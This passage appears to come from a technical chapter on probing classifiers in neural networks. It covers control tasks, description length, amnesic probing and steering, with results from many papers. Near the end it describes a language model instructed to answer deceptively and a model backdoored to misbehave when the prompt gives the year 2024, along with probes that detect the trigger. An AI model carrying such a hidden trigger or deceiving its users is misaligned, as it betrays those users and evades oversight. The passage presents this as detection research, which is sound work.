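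selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on activations from about 40,000 sentences, taken from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. The table shows results for the first of these layers, using linear probes and probes with a hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
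|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra units evidently improved the probe's memorisation far more than its detection of grammar. Linear probes can also memorise. The ordinary linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, still reproduced most of the random tags.

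ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, so the probe can rely on each word's usual tag. If so, the 0.6-point advantage is poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

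Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language partly means having memorised its words.

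Another problem is that selectivity depends on how clearly the layer identifies words as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on randomly tagged words, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had shown the opposite. It scored so high on the random tags because activations that identify a word already supply most of what the control task needs.

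### Random networks as a baseline

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. When trained on all the labelled data, probes on the untrained network came within 3 points of those on the best trained network at tagging parts of speech, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories.

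With 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common label.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's activations preserved the identity of neighbouring words, so that a probe with enough examples could memorise which combinations of words went with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring words from the activations. The classifiers did better with the untrained network than with any of the trained ones. Training had made neighbouring words harder to identify but grammar easier to learn from a few examples.

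*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls for choosing a probe, but the two can give different impressions of a layer. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network built on the same word vectors, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But selectivity, the drop in accuracy when the labels are randomised, was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe probably relied less on word identity in the trained one.

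A random network differs from a trained one in many ways. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated some of these differences in 13 trained image networks. As a probe, they used a linear regression that reconstructs a small patch of a layer's input from the layer's output. They scored it by R², the share of the input's variance it recovers. They then gave the layer random weights, kept its input the same, and fitted a new probe.

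In 10 of the 13 networks, the random weights preserved more of the input than the trained weights did, on average across layers. The difference in R², trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 to +0.039.

Spiridonov and colleagues next copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random weights. Copying the singular vectors, the directions that the weight matrix stretches or shrinks, raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the singular values lowered it in all 13, and so did matching how often each unit was active. In ResNet-50 the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003. A probe can therefore score nearly the same on trained and random weights even though training changed the layer in several ways that affect the score.

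In the last layer of VGG-16, the probe recovered 98% of the input variance when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 75% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones, so almost all of it came from the inputs that reached each layer rather than from the layer's learned weights.

Spiridonov and colleagues found that a count of directions predicted a probe's score. They counted the principal components that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input and divided by the number of output channels. The higher this ratio, the lower the probe's R², with Spearman correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 across networks. This link is expected for this probe, because a linear regression on 128 outputs can reconstruct at most 128 directions of the centred input.

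### How many bits the labels cost

Smaller probes and smaller training sets both revealed differences that accuracy had not shown. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined both effects into a single measure called description length. If a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations, the description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

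A label to which a probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions shorten the message. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the message also has to cover the cost of the probe itself. The online code does this by having both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any prediction. With K classes, each costs log₂ K bits.
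2. Both sides train a probe on those labels, starting from the same random weights.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and continue until none remain.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1}),

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i examples gives to the whole next block.

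For example, the table compares two layers on 16 examples with two classes. For each block, it gives the probability of the correct label for each example and the code length of the block.

| Examples | Layer A | Bits | Layer B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
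| Total | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy would be the same. Layer B's code is still about twice as long, because its probe needed more examples to predict that well. Encoding the labels without any predictions would take 16 bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo with a larger probe. On the layer of context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This is probably because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. Description length was shorter for the real tags, as expected, at 173 kilobits against 302. The gap was wider on the first contextual layer, at 96 kilobits against 515. When they tried ten probe designs on the context-free vectors, eight were more accurate on the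 random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

The measure also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. For part-of-speech tags in a second dataset, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. They started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the first contextual layer, the code kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random tags. The probe for the real tags was therefore much simpler, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

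Small differences in description length are less dependable. For recognising names of people and places, the online code was shorter on ELMo's second layer than on its first (26 kilobits against 27), but the variational code was shorter on the first (27 against 30). For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was longer for the random network than for the plain word vectors, although the random network's accuracy was higher.

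### The dispute over probe size

All these controls treat the probe's own learning as a source of error. Pimentel and colleagues reject that premise. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating I(T; R), the mutual information between a label T and an activation vector R. The expected cross-entropy of any probe q has two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL.

H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for a perfect predictor. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

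I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A weak probe has a large KL term, so it underestimates the information. A stronger probe gives a better estimate, and it cannot overestimate the information as long as we use its expected cross-entropy on new data. On this view, a probe that learns the task well simply shows that the activations contain the answer.

English part-of-speech tags, for instance, have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues found for the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Most of this information comes from the word itself. A probe on fixed word vectors, which ignore the sentence, left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's use of context added only 0.16 bits.

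In six of the eleven languages tested, probes performed slightly worse on BERT's activations than on the fixed vectors. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the fixed vectors, because an activation vector that differs for every sentence also determines which word is present. Even the best of 50 probes therefore did not recover all the information in the activations.

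By the same reasoning, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if BERT gives different activations to different sentences, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT. They therefore argue that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction.

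Supporters of simple probes want to measure how easily information can be extracted from a layer. Suppose a network has to decide whether two numbers have the same sign, and an early layer stores the two signs as separate features. This is the XOR pattern, so a linear probe fails until a later layer has computed the answer. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds at the early layer because it can compute the answer from the two signs. Its success shows that the answer can be computed from the early layer's activations, but someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had already computed it.

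The two sides are therefore estimating different quantities, and the usable information defined by Xu and colleagues has a separate value for each. A strong probe is suited to testing whether information survives up to a given layer, and a linear probe to testing whether the next layer could extract it with one weighted sum. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes looking for high accuracy and low complexity together. Plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity would show whether one layer beats another at every level or only at some.

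### Probes that work in any coordinates

What counts as "simple" can also depend on how a network stores its information. One network might store x and y as two features, while another with identical outputs stores x + y and x − y. A probe limited to one feature can read x from the first network but not from the second.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that a family of probes should not be sensitive to such differences. They prove that if two networks give the same output scores for every input, their last hidden layers differ only by an affine map,

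h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the output weights have full rank. A family of probes is stable if, for every probe on h, it also contains one that gives the same scores on h′. Linear probes with a constant pass this test, because changing the weights and the constant can undo any affine map.

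Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that its scoring functions form a finite-dimensional vector space. Apart from the trivial family that always scores zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of features, which are enough to solve XOR.

On a task that involves agreement between tokens, adding a single product of two linear scores to a linear probe raised its AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points for several sizes of the Pythia language model. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

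The theorem is a good reason to include linear probes but a weaker reason to exclude others. A probe with a fixed number of hidden units can also compensate for an affine change by adjusting its first set of weights. It fails only the other condition, closure under addition, because the sum of two such probes generally needs more hidden units. A finite-dimensional family can also contain very large probes. A full degree-2 probe on 512 features has 131,841 coefficients, so by Cover's theorem it could typically fit random two-class labels on that many examples.

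In practice, the usual L2 penalty undermines this stability because its effect depends on the scale of the features. Numerical rank also depends on that scale, so it lacks this stability too.

### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing. In the Othello network, for example, a linear probe could read the pieces reliably only as "mine" and "yours". *Bird's Eye* (2021) reports a more direct check, in which a linear probe could not reconstruct a graph from vectors made to represent it.

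Other arrangements can also prevent a linear probe from recovering a label. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months around a circle, and one in which a recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. A linear probe can still identify each month, as with the ten classes on a circle earlier, but no straight line separates the odd-numbered months from the even-numbered ones. A flat boundary also can't separate one shell from another that surrounds it.

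Comparing linear and nonlinear probes should show where this happens, but the comparison is difficult. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fitted both kinds to 25 language models, using texts in six languages. They trained the probes to identify either a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", or its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every layer in most languages. Their accuracy on the dictionary form fell with depth, from 0.9 to 0.3 in one model. Li and Subramani conclude that later layers store word identity in an increasingly nonlinear way.

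Their results support this only in part. They report in one place that nonlinear probes did better than linear ones on dictionary forms and declined less with depth, but in another that linear probes did better in all six languages, by 0.2 to 0.5, with the gap shrinking in later layers. A shrinking gap fits their conclusion, but it could also mean that both probes were getting worse.

The nonlinear probe was also smaller than the linear one, with only 64 hidden units for a task with thousands of possible answers. With 4,096 features and 5,000 dictionary forms, for example, the linear probe would have about 20 million weights and the nonlinear one about 580,000. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of nonlinearity with the effect of size.

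In the same study, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for dictionary forms. Li and Subramani attribute the low score to memorisation. But a word's spelling nearly always determines its dictionary form, just as it determines the random label in a control task. Any probe has to learn both in much the same way, so we can infer little about the network from low selectivity on dictionary forms.

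Li and Subramani also found that, in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a single principal component accounted for at least 90% of the variance of 4,096 features. Linear probes could still easily decode inflection there, so the relevant differences must have been in directions that account for little of the variance.

Changing the probe often affects the scores more than it affects how models compare. *GENEB* ranked 40 models of DNA sequences over 100 tasks with linear probes, and the ranking remained stable with nonlinear ones. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that several earlier studies got higher scores from more complex probes but similar relative trends. Spiridonov and colleagues compared their linear decoder with a much wider nonlinear one, and the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. The ranking can still change with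 the probe, as it did with the nearest-neighbour classifier on the satellite and aerial images.

### Correlated cues and new data

A probe can pass these controls and still have learned the wrong property. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a language model is reading a true statement. In the training data, 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones contain the word "not". A probe that detects "not" is then 90% accurate on held-out statements from the same collection. On a new collection with equal numbers of true and false statements, where "not" is equally common in both groups, its accuracy drops to 50%. If 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones contain "not", its accuracy drops to 10%.

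Selectivity would not reveal the mistake. If the control task gives each statement a random label, "not" no longer predicts the label, so the control score is about 50% and selectivity is still a high 40 points. Description length would not reveal it either, since a single word is an easy cue to learn and gives a short code. Training a probe on a random network might reveal it, because that network's activations can also show whether "not" is present. The most direct check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone and see whether it does as well as the probe.

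Hewitt and Liang found a cue of this kind in their own probes. The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name into a distinction that the network itself may not make. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. But a cue that usually works also raises overall accuracy on similar data, so that accuracy cannot show whether a distinction comes from the network or the probe.

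Results from methods other than probes can also fail to hold on other data. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers solved word analogies, such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", by adding and subtracting word vectors. GloVe vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one, so the linear pattern found in the first set was not a general property of the vectors.

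If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can design a control task to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position.

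The study used two controls. One gave all vectors from the same position a single random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any link between the labels and individual vectors. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore cannot explain the whole score, though another cue that varies among vectors at the same position could.

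## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can read a property from a layer even when the network's output barely reflects it. On one set of muscle recordings, Schumacher and colleagues found that a linear probe on a language model's activations scored an F1 of 1.00, while the model's written answers scored 0.175. A probe on a network with random weights still scored 0.93.

### Decodable, encoded and used

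High probe accuracy on new inputs is good evidence that a property is decodable. Researchers often also claim that the network encodes the property along the probe's direction (its weight vector), or that the network's output depends on the property, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Suppose a layer has two features. The first is y + n, where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is noise. The second is n alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers y exactly. But the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only in the first feature. The second feature carries no information about the class by itself, and the probe gives it a large weight only because it cancels the noise in the first.

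To find the direction in which the classes differ, a researcher needs the activations as well as the probe's weights. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, using a 2014 result by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. In this example, that turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), the direction between the class means.

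We cannot tell from either direction what the rest of the network does. If the next layer uses only the second feature, the class has no effect on the output, even though a probe can decode it perfectly. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means changing the activations, running the remaining layers, and comparing the outputs.

Early probing papers often did not test whether the network used the property that the probe could read. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Yonatan Belinkov lists what these papers took high probe accuracy to show, from the quality of a representation to how the network performs its task. Belinkov objects that researchers train the probe separately from the network, and that the network's own task does not affect the probe's score. The score can therefore show that activations correlate with a property, but not what role the property plays in the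 network's predictions. The evidence available to Belinkov was mixed. One study found that the layers where probes did best were not the ones that mattered most in fine-tuning. Another found that networks tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easy to extract, as measured by description length.

Lee and colleagues now define the two claims separately, as "representation formation" and "representation use". Formation means that a linear map predicts the property within a stated error, for a given model, layer and set of inputs. Use means that a specified change to the activations produces the corresponding change in the output, so the strength of a claim about use depends on the quality of the intervention.

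### Properties that are useless but decodable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that is not useful to the network. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help the network choose an answer. They built similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects.

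For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples in which the property varied. They then froze all the networks and fitted probes on sentences with both values of the property, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives probe accuracy for a network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
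|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across four network designs, the two versions never differed by more than 2.6 points. Much of the decodable information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging network on the full collection from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors and a constant property, probes scored between 61% and 71%.

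The sets were probably not perfectly constant, because the rules for labelling tense and number agreed with the standard labels only 88 to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the *c* well above chance even though it was unrelated to the answer. They detected it less well in smaller networks.

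Probe accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the property was useful for the network's task. This does not show that the networks trained on mixed tenses did not use tense. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the results are about decodability in general rather than linear decodability.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from the activations and measuring what happened to the network's predictions. For a property with two values, the procedure is:

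1. Fit a linear probe for the property, with weight vector w.
2. Project its direction out of every activation vector, replacing h with h − (w · h / |w|²) w.
3. Fit a new probe on the result and repeat, until no linear probe beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the changed activations through the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.

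One round of removal is usually not enough. In the two-feature example, removing the direction (1, −1) leaves both features equal to y/2 + n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a new probe still predicts the class with 69% accuracy.

For a property with more than two labels, the probe has a weight vector for each label, and each round removes one direction per label. The exact rank of the activation matrix falls by the number of directions removed, provided that the activations varied along all of them. Numerical rank can rise instead. In the earlier example where one of 512 equal features grew 10,000-fold, the numerical rank at a tolerance of 0.001 was 1. Removing that feature would raise the numerical rank to 511.

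Removing so many directions could damage a network regardless of what information they held, so Elazar and colleagues also tried removing the same number of random directions. They applied both procedures to BERT's last layer, which has 768 features, and measured how often BERT predicted the correct word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
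|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on part of speech. Removing information about the 12 tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy at this layer. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical role, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the predictions.

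Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. The Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy, calculated from the table, is −0.09. But the loss was always larger when more directions were removed, so it partly measures how much of the layer was taken out. Subtracting the loss from random removal raises the correlation to 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation is reliable. The contrast between phrase boundaries and part of speech, both of which were easy to decode, is stronger evidence.

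The effect also depended on the type of word. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT then often replaced small grammatical words with words such as nouns and verbs, for example "and" with "rotate".

### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

Projection removes only what a linear probe can find. With the XOR points, a probe fitted by cross-entropy finds no direction to remove, but a later layer could still compute the colour by multiplying the two features.

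Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such recovery inside BERT. They removed part-of-speech information from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and fitted new probes on them. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with no words hidden, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than on an intact network. If word predictions stay accurate after this kind of removal, the network may not need the property, or it may have rebuilt the property from what was left. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold several copies of the same information, so its behaviour can stay the same after a removal even if it uses the property.

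Removing a probe's direction can also remove too much. For example, projecting out the direction of the truth probe that relied on the word "not" would remove information about negation, and that loss could explain any change in the network's answers. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra features and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 73.8%. Restoring the labels could therefore repair most of the damage, although the recovery was also helped by retraining, which raised the intact network's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

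Removing fewer directions is one way to reduce the damage. If all classes have the same mean, no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant prediction. Cross-entropy is convex in the probe's scores, so replacing each activation vector with its class mean never increases the average loss, and when the means are equal, every input then gets the same scores. The differences between K class means span at most K − 1 directions, so erasing the 41 grammatical roles would take at most 40 directions on the data used to compute the means, instead of 738. In the two-feature example, removing the first feature erases the class in one step and keeps the noise. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, performs linear erasure in closed form, without fitting a series of probes. It does not solve the XOR problem, because its guarantee covers only linear probes.

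*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured both kinds of failure. BERT had to choose a verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers changed the activations to alter the subject's grammatical number, then used separate probes to check the result. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged. In this task, the other property was the number of the nearby noun. This selectivity is unrelated to the control-task measure of the same name.

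In BERT's last layer, Elazar and colleagues' projection method scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of probes but pushes the activations to the opposite value, such as plural instead of singular, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Three nonlinear methods were also fairly complete, at 0.73 to 0.89, but less selective, at 0.37 to 0.40. They did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers. No method was reliable in every layer.

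Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores low on completeness because removing number produces activations unlike any the checking probes were trained on. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. If they are right, a low score could mean that the removal failed or that the checking probe did. Swapping singular for plural avoids this problem, because real sentences of both kinds exist.

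They also answer some earlier critics of causal probing, who had shown that networks could relearn a removed property when trained further. Further training is a fair test of whether the information is permanently gone, but it is less relevant to whether the network relies on the property with its current weights.

### Unnatural activations and matched controls

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces the part of one input's activation vector that lies along a direction with the same part from another input's vector. Both methods can change the output through a part of the network that real inputs never activate.

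Steering along a probe's direction, patching it and removing it can all suggest that a network uses the class when it does not. Suppose a layer has two features. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the output does not depend on it. The second is zero for every real input, but changing it would change the output. A probe with weights (1, 1) decodes the class perfectly, because the second feature is always zero. Steering along (1, 1) changes the second feature and therefore the output. Patching the component along (1, 1) from a class 1 input into a class −1 input turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which also changes the output. Removing that component turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which changes the output too.

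The usual safeguard is a matched control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) repeated each steering experiment with random directions scaled to the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions and steered the language model Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points. The change was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither change was statistically significant.

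Such controls rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect. They are less useful against the unused pathway in the example. In a layer with thousands of features, a random direction would barely change the dormant one, so it would have little effect on the output and the misleading direction would pass the test. It is better to check whether the changed activations stay within the range that real inputs produce, both for individual features and for combinations of them.

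### Probe directions in recent language models

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that reads a property best is also the one that changes behaviour most. They used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two properties, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They built a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance within classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise well, and a large λ gives the mean difference. In the first example of this section, with noise of variance 1, the direction moves from (1, −1) through (2, −1) at λ = 1 to (1, 0).

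Steering a model strongly can change its behaviour in many ways, so they compared directions at equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two were about equally strong, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.11. In every model, the most effective steering direction for either property lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

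The example suggests why, since pushing along (1, −1) changes the noise feature as well as the class feature, which a real change of class would not do. A weak steering effect from a probe direction may therefore mean only that the researcher pushed in the wrong direction. A strong effect shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model relies on it without intervention.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed a direction instead of adding one. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting that direction out changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

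To find out which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of 16,384. They then removed 16 of these learned directions at a time:

- The 16 closest to the probe's direction changed 6.8% of answers.
- Sixteen that were close to the probe's direction and to which the output was also sensitive changed 12.1%.
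- Sixteen random ones changed 0.7%.

The directions closest to the probe's made up 13.9% of the activations' length, compared with 5.7% for the more effective group, so the size of the change does not explain why they had less effect. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which directions affected the answers. In a related test, removing 16 directions chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's score on real inputs changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction.

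Subtracting the direction mostly reduced the model's general tendency to answer "True". Among 90 changed answers in one test of the 12.1% group, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. If the model had lost track of which statements were true, we might expect a more even split. Subtracting a learned direction's whole contribution also removes its average, which could push all answers the same way. *Steering the Language Axis* avoids this by subtracting only each input's deviation from the mean. A similar test on Gemma would help separate the effect of removing the average from the effect of removing the differences between inputs. The Gemma study covers one model and mainly one layer, and the 82% of answers that did not change may have relied on the same information held elsewhere in the model.

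Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by patching or steering. They consider it a mistake to infer from a probe's high accuracy that the network uses the information. But some applications only require that the information be decodable. They describe a language model trained to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction distinguished inputs that triggered the bad behaviour from other inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector can work even if the model never uses the direction, as long as the signal continues to accompany the behaviour on new inputs.
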